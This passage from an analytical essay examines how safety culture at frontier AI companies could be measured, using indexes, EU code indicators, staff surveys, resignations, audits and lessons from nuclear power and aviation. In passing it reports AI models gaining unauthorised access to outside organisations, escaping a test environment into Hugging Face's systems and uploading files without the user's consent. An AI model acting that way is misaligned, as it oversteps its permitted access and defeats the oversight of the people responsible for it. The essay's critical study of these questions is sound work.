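A better test of the culture scores would be whether they predict conduct. Someone could list the specific promises in each framework, check a year later which ones the company had kept, and see whether companies with higher culture scores had kept more of them. With twelve companies, only a correlation of about 0.58 or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but the test would still be more informative than a fourth scorecard.

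### What public rating can achieve

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create reputational pressure, and the press has covered its results. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades on existential safety. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported the reviewers' finding that four leading companies had weakened their commitments to pause.

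It is less clear that this pressure changes what companies do. After the winter 2025 grades, Meta climbed from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the survey. Both had received bad publicity, so something else must explain why they moved in opposite directions.

The ratings may have been more successful at getting companies to disclose information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. By June 2026, Anthropic had also published a whistleblower policy, as the index had recommended a year earlier. Anthropic might have done so anyway, because new laws in California and the EU were pushing companies to publish more about their safety practices. The EU's code of practice also lists signs of a healthy risk culture.

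Comparing versions of a document is probably the best use of this method, because the question is then about the text itself. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Such changes don't prove that the culture got worse, but the company should have to explain them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

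Assessors who have access to a company can also use its rating to decide what to ask for. NVIDIA's 75% is poor evidence of a strong risk culture, but the published statements it is based on are easy to check. An assessor could ask when the company last held a safety drill, who took part and what it changed afterwards.

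## Evidence from inside AI companies

Published frameworks show what AI companies have promised, but staff are much better placed to know whether managers keep those promises. Staff can share what they know in surveys, in public or with auditors. Most of the leading AI companies have signed an EU code that treats what staff report as evidence about culture.

### The EU's seven indicators

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part about severe risks. Under its Measure 8.3, signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

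1. Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly communicating the company's framework to staff.
2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk, and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and reduce these risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
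5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

These are only examples, and the list ends in "and/or", so a company can probably choose among them. None has a pass mark, so a company could cite a survey in which 60% of staff were comfortable raising concerns, or one that only a fifth of staff answered.

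The indicators also measure whether staff can raise a concern more than whether raising it makes any difference. In the launch case, the engineer was comfortable enough to raise a doubt, and the head of release listened for twenty minutes. The company could therefore do well on the fourth indicator while treating every unclear result as a pass. The second and fifth indicators come closer to measuring whether concerns make a difference, but an assessor would have to follow particular concerns from the first message to the final decision.

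Two other parts of the chapter may be more useful for measurement. Under Measure 8.1, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be responsible for research or products, which an outsider can check from an organisation chart. Measure 10.1 has signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. These records could provide the dated files that a fair review of decisions needs. However, companies may compile the information after the Office asks for it, when hindsight can distort it.

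### What the AI Office can demand

The code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, and noted that companies that sign must still comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

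Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence of a healthy culture. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which is a good reason for a company to sign whatever its culture is like. xAI promised to promote a healthy risk culture, and a year later it received an F for governance in the AI Safety Index.

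The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, adds that it can demand documents and order companies to fix problems. The Office also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended.

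If a signatory cites a staff survey as evidence of its risk culture, the Office should be able to ask for the results. But the code doesn't require a survey, and a disappointing result would be a poor basis for a fine.

The AI Office has started with topics other than risk culture. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, describes requests about two incidents that summer, the Hugging Face hack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. An EU official said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring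 of how people use models, but did not mention risk culture.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Staffing also limits what the Office can do. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The experts behind the safety chapter had called for an AI safety unit of 100. A culture review like the IAEA's takes weeks, so the Office is unlikely to review many companies this way soon.

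### Surveys of AI workers

In a survey that Movchan Agency released in October 2026, 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). As reasons, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing shares in the company.

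The figure covers more than safety, because the question was about "safety, capability, or accuracy concerns". Someone who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy would count towards it. "AI workers" could include both people who test frontier models and people who add chatbots to shopping websites.

Generalising from the 82% requires knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 AI workers have kept quiet about a concern. If 10% of those 3,000 answer a survey about staying silent, but only 1% of the other 7,000 do, then 300 of the 370 respondents will have kept quiet. That is 81% of respondents, compared with 30% of all the workers. Sending the same invitation to ten times as many people would not correct this, because the same kinds of people would answer.

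Mousicos also reports that 72% of respondents would support some form of pause on AI capabilities. Most AI workers may be worried, or worried people may have been more likely to take the survey. We would also need a comparison with other industries, since many nurses and bankers have presumably also kept quiet in a meeting at least once.

#### A validated scale for something else

Far more published evidence exists about another questionnaire. *Measuring AI Leadership* (Akben and Coyne, 2026) describes scales for 36 behaviours of managers whose teams work with AI, with three questions for each behaviour. Akben and Coyne checked whether the questions matched the definitions of the behaviours, used answers from 589 leaders to choose the best questions, and tested the result on 601 other leaders. They split the second sample into groups of 201, 202 and 198, and gave each group a different set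 of questions.

Some of the behaviours sound relevant to safety culture, such as enforcing ethical limits when this requires sacrifices and making it safe for staff to disagree with an AI system's output. But the scales are about using AI at work, and a manager can encourage staff to question a chatbot's answers and still dislike engineers who want to delay a launch.

The scores were related to outcomes such as faster decisions, growth and better management of AI risks. Akben and Coyne measured these outcomes at the same time as the behaviours, so the study doesn't show that the scores predict later outcomes. The leaders probably also rated both the behaviours and the outcomes themselves, which can inflate the link. Coyne works for a company called Signalead, and the practitioner version sorts the behaviours into three "Signals", so there may also be a commercial interest.

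The published validation is still valuable because it lets critics find these limits. With the Movchan figure, anyone who sees only the percentages has to guess at the limits. But better statistics aren't a good enough reason for an AI company to use the leadership scales to measure its safety culture. It would do better to start with questions from the nuclear or aviation surveys and test them on its own staff.

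#### Asking staff at named companies

AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection for AI whistleblowers, designed a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they can use. The core part takes about five minutes. AIWI promises to publish a report.

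It is difficult to keep impostors out of a survey without identifying respondents. AIWI plans to recruit through channels where it can partly verify who people are, ask simple questions that only insiders could answer, and remove contradictory responses. It promises "no metadata collection", but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but respondents afraid of losing their jobs could reasonably want to know what each one covers.

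Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI won't compare companies. This removes one reason to exaggerate, since nobody can make their own company look better or worse than a rival. But the results also can't show which company has the healthiest speak-up culture. AIWI's campaigning might also attract respondents who already distrust their employers.

Companies' answers about their own policies are no substitute for asking their staff. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies, for example, whether their whistleblowing policies protect former employees and contractors, and whether staff can report pressure to suppress safety concerns. A company can truthfully answer yes to such questions even if most of its engineers have never heard of the policy. To find out whether staff know the policy, someone could ask a random sample of them where they would report a concern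 about their manager, and compare their answers with what the policy says.

Staff who know about a reporting channel may still have good reasons to avoid it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Boeing's reporting system had a similar conflict of interest.

### David Robinson's resignation essay

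Employees who resign can describe events that a survey would never ask about. David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October 2026 after three and a half years, and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches, so he had seen many release decisions at close range. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main claims from a report by TechCrunch. Some are easier to test than others:

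| Robinson's claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| He never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe | Staff CVs, and whether anyone with such experience has a say in releases |
| He and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes | Calendars, and a list of proposed changes that nobody took up |
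| Trial and error guarantees periodic failures, and their scale is growing | A dated log of incidents and how serious each one was |
| The culture is "broken" | A full assessment, with interviews at several levels of the company |

The first claim would be fairly easy to check, but it depends on whom Robinson happened to meet. The third is partly an argument about OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then improving the safeguards after finding problems. Aviation also learns from failures, so the argument depends on how much harm each failure can do before someone fixes it. The last claim is Robinson's overall judgement, and other employees could disagree with that judgement while accepting every fact in the essay.

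In a passage that Constantin quotes, Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He blamed the culture and the pace of work rather than them, and thought that better judgement by individuals wouldn't fix the problem. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to operate with the necessary care, "but other people do", and he wanted stronger incentives from outside the company.

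OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds back models when necessary. He also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of this. But the statement Bot Mutiny quotes doesn't address Robinson's claims about experience or lack of time, both of which OpenAI could answer with figures.

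Robinson acknowledged hiring a PR firm but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone. The firm may explain why so many people heard about the essay, though it has little bearing on whether the essay's claims are true.

#### Jan Leike in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, had made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time.

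An auditor could measure part of what Leike complained about. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to his team, yet Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare recounts. The company's records should show how much computing the team asked for, how much it got and who turned down the requests. An auditor could learn more from them than from another statement about priorities.

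The two resignations may not be independent evidence of the same problem. Robinson and Leike overlapped at OpenAI for about a year, and Leike's statement was widely known. Robinson may have noticed the same things himself, or he may have interpreted events partly in light of Leike's complaint. His more recent observations are therefore better evidence of a lasting problem than his agreement with Leike's overall verdict.

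### Who leaves and who stays silent

Not every public resignation from an AI company is evidence about its safety culture, because people resign for many reasons. In February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew (2026). One of them, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote about pressure to set aside what matters most, but also about crises beyond AI, and planned to study poetry.

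Counting resignations over safety would be a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 staff. At the first, 100 people have serious safety concerns, ten of them resign and five explain why in public. At the second, 400 people do, but most would lose valuable shares by leaving and have signed strict confidentiality agreements. Ten of them resign and one explains why in public. Newspapers would report five safety resignations at the first company and one at the second, although four times as many people at the second are worried.

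Confidentiality makes practitioners' views harder to measure. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind want permission to talk publicly about the dangers of AI. Silence from Google staff is therefore poor evidence that they are satisfied.

Departures can also raise staff survey scores. Suppose 100 safety researchers rate their company's climate from 1 to 5. Sixty give it a 4 and 40 give it a 2, so the average is 3.2. If 30 of the unhappy ones leave before the next survey, the average rises to 3.7, though nobody has changed their mind and the company has lost the people most likely to object. OpenAI may have had this problem. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, resignations had decimated the staff working on the risks of highly capable AI (Fortune, 2024). Anyone comparing surveys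 from before and after such departures should separately report the before and after averages for people who answered both.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave have less reason to stay and complain. Skilled AI researchers can usually find another job quickly. A company might therefore hear few complaints from inside and then lose several people at once.

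Some staff complain without leaving. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers putting pressure on their own companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources were alarmed by the gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it. Some also thought that executives did not understand how large the risks were, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (Novara Media, 2026).

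This evidence is useful because some of it comes from people who haven't given up on their employer. It shows that some staff at both companies are seriously concerned. But two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, and they chose to talk to a journalist, so we can't tell whether 5% or 80% of their colleagues share their concerns. Open disagreement could even be a good sign if managers listen to it, much as more error reports were a good sign in Edmondson's hospitals. But staff who have to go to a reporter anonymously presumably don't think their managers are listening.

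#### The three dismissals

How a company treats people who speak up affects what everyone else will say. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two days earlier, its president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs.

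*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of Korbak, Balesni and Wang's side. Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. Balesni reports being told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. This is an account by advocates, since Koch and his two co-authors support whistleblowers and Koch founded AIWI.

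The public evidence doesn't settle whether the dismissals were retaliation. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher can break a sensible rule. An assessor could compare the three cases with others in which staff shared similar information without permission, for example with a customer or a future employer. If those people got only a warning, retaliation would be a much more plausible explanation. The assessor could also check whether the rules on talking to evaluators were clear before anyone broke them.

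The case also shows a gap in the EU's seventh indicator, which protects people who give information to "competent authorities". That term probably doesn't include private evaluators, so a company could dismiss someone for telling an evaluator too much and still satisfy the indicator.

To learn more from departures, a company could pay an outside body to interview everyone who leaves, including those who never speak publicly, and a random sample of current employees. The interviewer would ask both groups the same questions about recent releases. If both groups describe the same problems, the company can't attribute the complaints to a few bitter former employees.

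### Proposals for audits

An auditor with access to a company's records could check much of this testimony. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts verify AI companies' safety claims and examine how the companies work as a whole. The proposed audits cover decision-making because a company can do harm even with a model it never releases.

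The auditors would need deep access to private company information, including governance records, interviews with staff, details of training and figures on how the company divides its computing power. Those figures could settle a dispute like Leike's. In the launch case, the governance records would show whether anyone wrote down the engineer's doubt. Auditors could then interview the engineer without the head of release in the room, and check whether people who had asked for delays were still being invited to release meetings.

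Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular AI systems. At the second, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation, so a serious examination of culture would probably begin here. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two not yet feasible.

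Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring of the fastest-changing parts and a new review after a major release or incident, because a finding can become out of date within days when a model changes. They count safety culture among the slower-changing parts, which they would assess in depth only occasionally. Culture may change faster at AI companies than this suggests. If a third of a safety team resigns in a summer, interviews from the year before are out of date, so departures on that scale should probably lead to a new review too.

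Auditors also need independence from the companies they assess. The proposal would require them to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and follow standard terms so that companies can't pick a lenient auditor. Consultants can criticise a company that pays them, and those commissioned by FirstEnergy judged it harshly over Davis-Besse. But the hole in the reactor was already public knowledge, and a consultant who hopes for repeat business may find it harder to criticise a company with no public failures.

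#### Culture as part of a safety case

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed requiring developers to show a regulator that their activities keep risks below set limits. One illustrative limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. Developers would support their case with technical evidence about the model and operational evidence about the organisation, including its safety culture, information security and capacity to respond to emergencies.

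It's hard to see how a good culture score could reduce a probability by a definite amount. Its main use may be in deciding how far to trust the technical evidence. Suppose a company's tests put the risk at 0.5 in 100,000, comfortably within the limit. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that staff noticed a serious flaw in the tests and were afraid to mention it, and that with such a flaw the true risk would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then about:

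0.999 × 0.5/100,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 ≈ 1.5 in 100,000

The hidden flaw adds twice as much risk as the tests measured, and takes the company over the limit. To show that it is within the limit, the company would need evidence that the chance of such silence is below about 1 in 2,000, which no survey or set of interviews could provide. Regulators who set very low limits on risk should therefore ask for safeguards that still work when staff keep quiet, such as a second team that repeats the tests without seeing the first team's results.

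#### Has anyone done such an audit?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described their first level as the peak of current practice, which implies that nobody had yet audited an AI company in the way their second level requires. Since then, outside evaluators have investigated the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it is a great idea to give evaluators "employee-like access". An investigation of one incident can uncover cultural problems, but it starts from a known failure, as the assessment of Davis-Besse did. The White House accord's promise to work with an auditor or evaluator is only "morally binding", in President Trump's words. A company could also keep that promise by having someone test its models without interviewing any staff.

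Whatever the truth about the three dismissals, OpenAI's staff now have reason to be careful with outsiders. The company should therefore promise in writing, before an auditor interviews anyone, not to punish people for what they tell the auditor. Airline managers and pilots' unions make a similar promise before a cockpit audit.

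## Whether methods from nuclear power and aviation work for AI companies

David Robinson thinks AI companies should learn from the people who keep reactors and aircraft safe. Nobody seems to have done a full culture audit of an AI company yet, so we can't look up whether methods from nuclear power and aviation work there. Whether they work depends partly on why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents, and researchers have disagreed about that for decades.

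### Good habits or good luck

The first studies of high-reliability organisations looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and a nuclear aircraft carrier. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a LessWrong post, summarises five principles that the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew from such organisations. The right-hand column lists ways an assessor might look for each principle at an AI company.

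| Principle | What people do | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a near miss as a sign of weakness, not of safety | The share of near misses that someone investigated |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look behind convenient labels | How often staff changed their first explanation of an incident |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watch what is happening now, not just the plan | Whether managers know what their AI agents did this week |
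| Commitment to resilience | Practise recovering from surprises | How many minutes staff need to stop a model in a drill |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide | How often the engineer who ran a test decided whether to repeat it |

The way staff classify a problem can affect how seriously they take it. NASA staff sorted glitches into known ones ("in-family") and new ones ("out-of-family"). Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, they classed the damage to it as a maintenance-level tile problem, which made it seem less important than it was.

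The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic, arguing in 1984 that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. These systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and *tight coupling*, meaning one failure quickly leads to the next. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the instruments gave partly contradictory readings and that the operators had trained only for the problems they expected. Perrow doubted that more safeguards would solve this, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

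Scores for the five principles should help distinguish safer companies from more dangerous ones if Weick and Sutcliffe are right. If Perrow is right, an assessor should focus more on the system itself, including how many AI agents act on one another's output and how quickly staff can stop the agents.

Both views are hard to test. Researchers chose high-reliability organisations for their good records, and didn't compare them with organisations that followed the same principles but failed. A good record can also be due to luck. The US nuclear arsenal has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but the political scientist Scott Sagan found many near misses in its history. No safe record can refute Perrow's prediction that an accident will happen eventually.

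Hospitals provide some evidence that organisations can learn the principles. The LessWrong post describes a programme in which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The writer found the zero hard to believe, with good reason. Staff had to report an event before a specialist decided whether it needed investigation, and doctors had no formal training in how to report. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from changes in what people reported or how they classified it.

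### The case for transfer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many expressed doubt that governments could copy the IAEA for AI, but the works on safety regulation within a country were fairly optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI isn't unusual enough to need a new science of safety. (AUC is a common measure of a model's performance.) Their best example is *site reliability engineering*, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. A company decides in advance how much failure it will accept. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, it has an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of downtime a month. Once that is used up, engineers can delay new features. Senior managers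 can often overrule them, but the process makes this deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

Software companies can follow a safety rule that delays launches, but the rule mostly serves their commercial interests, because an outage annoys customers within minutes and costs the company money. By contrast, a small chance that an AI model will help a terrorist does not affect this quarter's sales. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulators may have to step in where safety and profit conflict.

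#### AI work is less routine

Safety cultures usually grow around routines such as checklists and drills. A pilot lands thousands of times and finds out immediately how each landing went. An AI company releases a few major models a year and may not learn for years whether one of them helped somebody make a weapon. The LessWrong post similarly says that nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals get much faster feedback than AI researchers do. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would probably be strangers to the people who released the model.

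But much of the work at an AI company is more repetitive than its launches. Staff run the same tests on version after version, respond to alerts and decide who gets access to which systems. Methods designed for routine work should transfer fairly well to these tasks. For launches, the post suggests looking at how engineers design new aircraft instead of how crews operate them. That is a better comparison, although the 737 MAX shows that aircraft designers can also make serious mistakes.

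#### The hazards are poorly understood

Nuclear inspectors knew that boric acid on a reactor lid was a warning sign, even if those at Davis-Besse failed to pursue it. Barkett and colleagues concede that AI is different, because it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. They reply that invisible hazards are even more worrying. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a measure borrowed from nuclear power or aviation is valid for AI companies.

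Some methods from nuclear power and aviation require much less understanding of the hazard than others. An assessor can count overdue tests, or check whether staff get answers to their concerns, without knowing how a model might cause a disaster. Estimating the probability of that disaster is harder, because AI companies lack the nuclear industry's failure records. According to Hatz, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear method wouldn't work for AI.

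Navaie uses high-reliability research more loosely, to argue for rigour in AI safety papers. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar hazards, but it also makes evidence from aircraft carriers little help in judging whether the proposed norms would prevent accidents.

#### Culture is not a part to install

Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something engineers can install like an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. For example, a company might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every launch. Experiments have found that devil's advocates have limited effects when their dissent isn't genuine or when colleagues see it as a formality.

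The objection that safety culture can't be installed is a good one against buying a "safety culture package", but a weaker one against measurement. Doctors can measure blood pressure without being able to give a patient a healthy heart. Some interventions also help. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that team training can improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy.

On one view, permission to raise a concern isn't enough, and the organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. An assessor could measure this by listing the concerns that staff raised last year, then counting how many led automatically to a step the company had promised, such as ten more days of testing, and how many had to be argued from scratch.

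### Too few disasters and too few companies

Even if a method seems suitable for AI companies, someone has to check that it predicts what happens there. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to test whether companies with good scores avoid them.

Suppose each launch has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The probability of *n* launches in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still plausible after a clean record, we look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

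(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a company has had n launches without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the chance of catastrophe per launch is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 such launches, the limit is about 10%, or 9.5% without the approximation. The record is therefore consistent with a 9% chance of catastrophe at each launch, which hardly anyone would accept. A company would need about 30,000 launches without a catastrophe to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000.

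The calculation is also too generous, because it assumes that every launch is equally risky. A model released in late 2026 can do far more than one from 2023, so a 2023 launch without incident is little evidence that the later model is safe.

Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Fortune (2025) reported on an edition of the AI Safety Index that graded eight companies. With eight companies, a correlation between culture scores and incidents has to exceed about 0.71, in either direction, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold comes from the formula

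r = t/√(t² + n − 2)

where *n* is the number of companies and *t* is a value from a standard table, here 2.45.

In the pooled studies of ordinary workplaces, group safety climate and accidents correlated at −0.39. If the true correlation for AI companies were as strong, a study of eight companies would have only about a 15% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 50 companies. A significant result from eight companies would also greatly exaggerate the link, because no correlation weaker than 0.71 would count as significant.

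Researchers could follow the same companies for several years, but observing eight companies once a year for five years would not give them 40 independent observations. OpenAI, for example, will probably have many of the same managers and habits in 2027 as in 2026.

### Near misses and waivers

The researchers who studied nuclear plants had a similar problem, and used unplanned shutdowns and other lesser events instead of meltdowns. An AI company could do the same with near misses, such as a model getting past a restriction without causing serious harm.

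Suppose the launch company records 50 near misses one year and 30 the next. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so two years of near misses can show a change that a count of catastrophes could not. But the company still wouldn't know its risk of catastrophe. If there is one catastrophe for every 1,000 near misses, 50 near misses a year imply a risk of about 5% a year, but if there is one for every 100,000, the risk is 0.05%. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and some kinds of catastrophe may not have near misses at all. As with medication errors, fewer reports could also mean that staff have become less willing to report.

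In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a scheme for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) describes some of OpenAI's six new reports. In one case, an AI agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. The reports are useful as case studies, but we can't estimate a rate from them without knowing how many cases OpenAI found, how hard it looked and how it chose which to publish. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system modelled on US aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting scheme. NASA runs that scheme, so neither the airlines nor the FAA decides which reports to count.

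An assessor can count waivers without waiting for something to go wrong. Suppose the launch company makes 40 releases in two years, counting small updates, and waives a test for ten of them. Engineers have to fix a safety problem within a month of release in four of those ten, but in only three of the other 30. A gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This would be fair evidence that waivers predict problems, though hurry might be causing both the waivers and the problems.

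The number of waivers can also fall because a company has lowered its standards. If staff keep skipping a test, managers may eventually remove it from the rules, so staff no longer need a waiver to skip it. The lower count would then look like an improvement.

### Challenger and the 737 MAX

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar shift in standards at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

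Engineers had openly documented damage to the shuttle's O-rings for years. But as Barkett and colleagues explain, each safe return seemed to confirm that some damage was acceptable. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and the burden of proof gradually reversed until, by 1986, anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. On Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

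The space shuttle flew 24 times without a fatal accident before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5%.

When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing decided to compete by modifying the 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modified plane, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more control over the plane and made it rely on a single sensor, and each time someone assessed the change as acceptable. Faulty sensor data contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

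The FAA might have caught the problem, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf. According to a Congressional investigation that Barkett and colleagues cite, FAA managers also overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed to the subsystem's good record on a military tanker, although the version on the 737 MAX differed in important ways. An AI company makes much the same argument if it uses the uneventful release of one model as evidence that a more capable one is safe.

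Challenger seems to fit Vaughan's idea better than the 737 MAX does. NASA saw the same kind of damage repeatedly and got used to it. Boeing's engineers made a series of small compromises, but they had no long history of MCAS failures to get used to before the first crash. Kroll and colleagues also write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work, which sounds less like sincere belief.

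### Does the pattern fit AI?

Barkett and colleagues use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift, and argue that all four are now present in AI development:

- pressure to produce
- false assurance from past success
- structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides up its work keeps information from the people who need it
- erosion of independent oversight

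Pressure to produce at AI companies is plausible, but the evidence cited for its effects is thin. The claim that people who urge caution at these companies now bear the burden of proof is based on four cited works, three of them from 2014 to 2018. Those works can explain why a race might create such pressure, but they don't show what happens in a release meeting in 2026.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that two employees warned senior executives about security months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. This closely resembles the reversed burden of proof at NASA, although it is one newspaper's account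 of one dispute.

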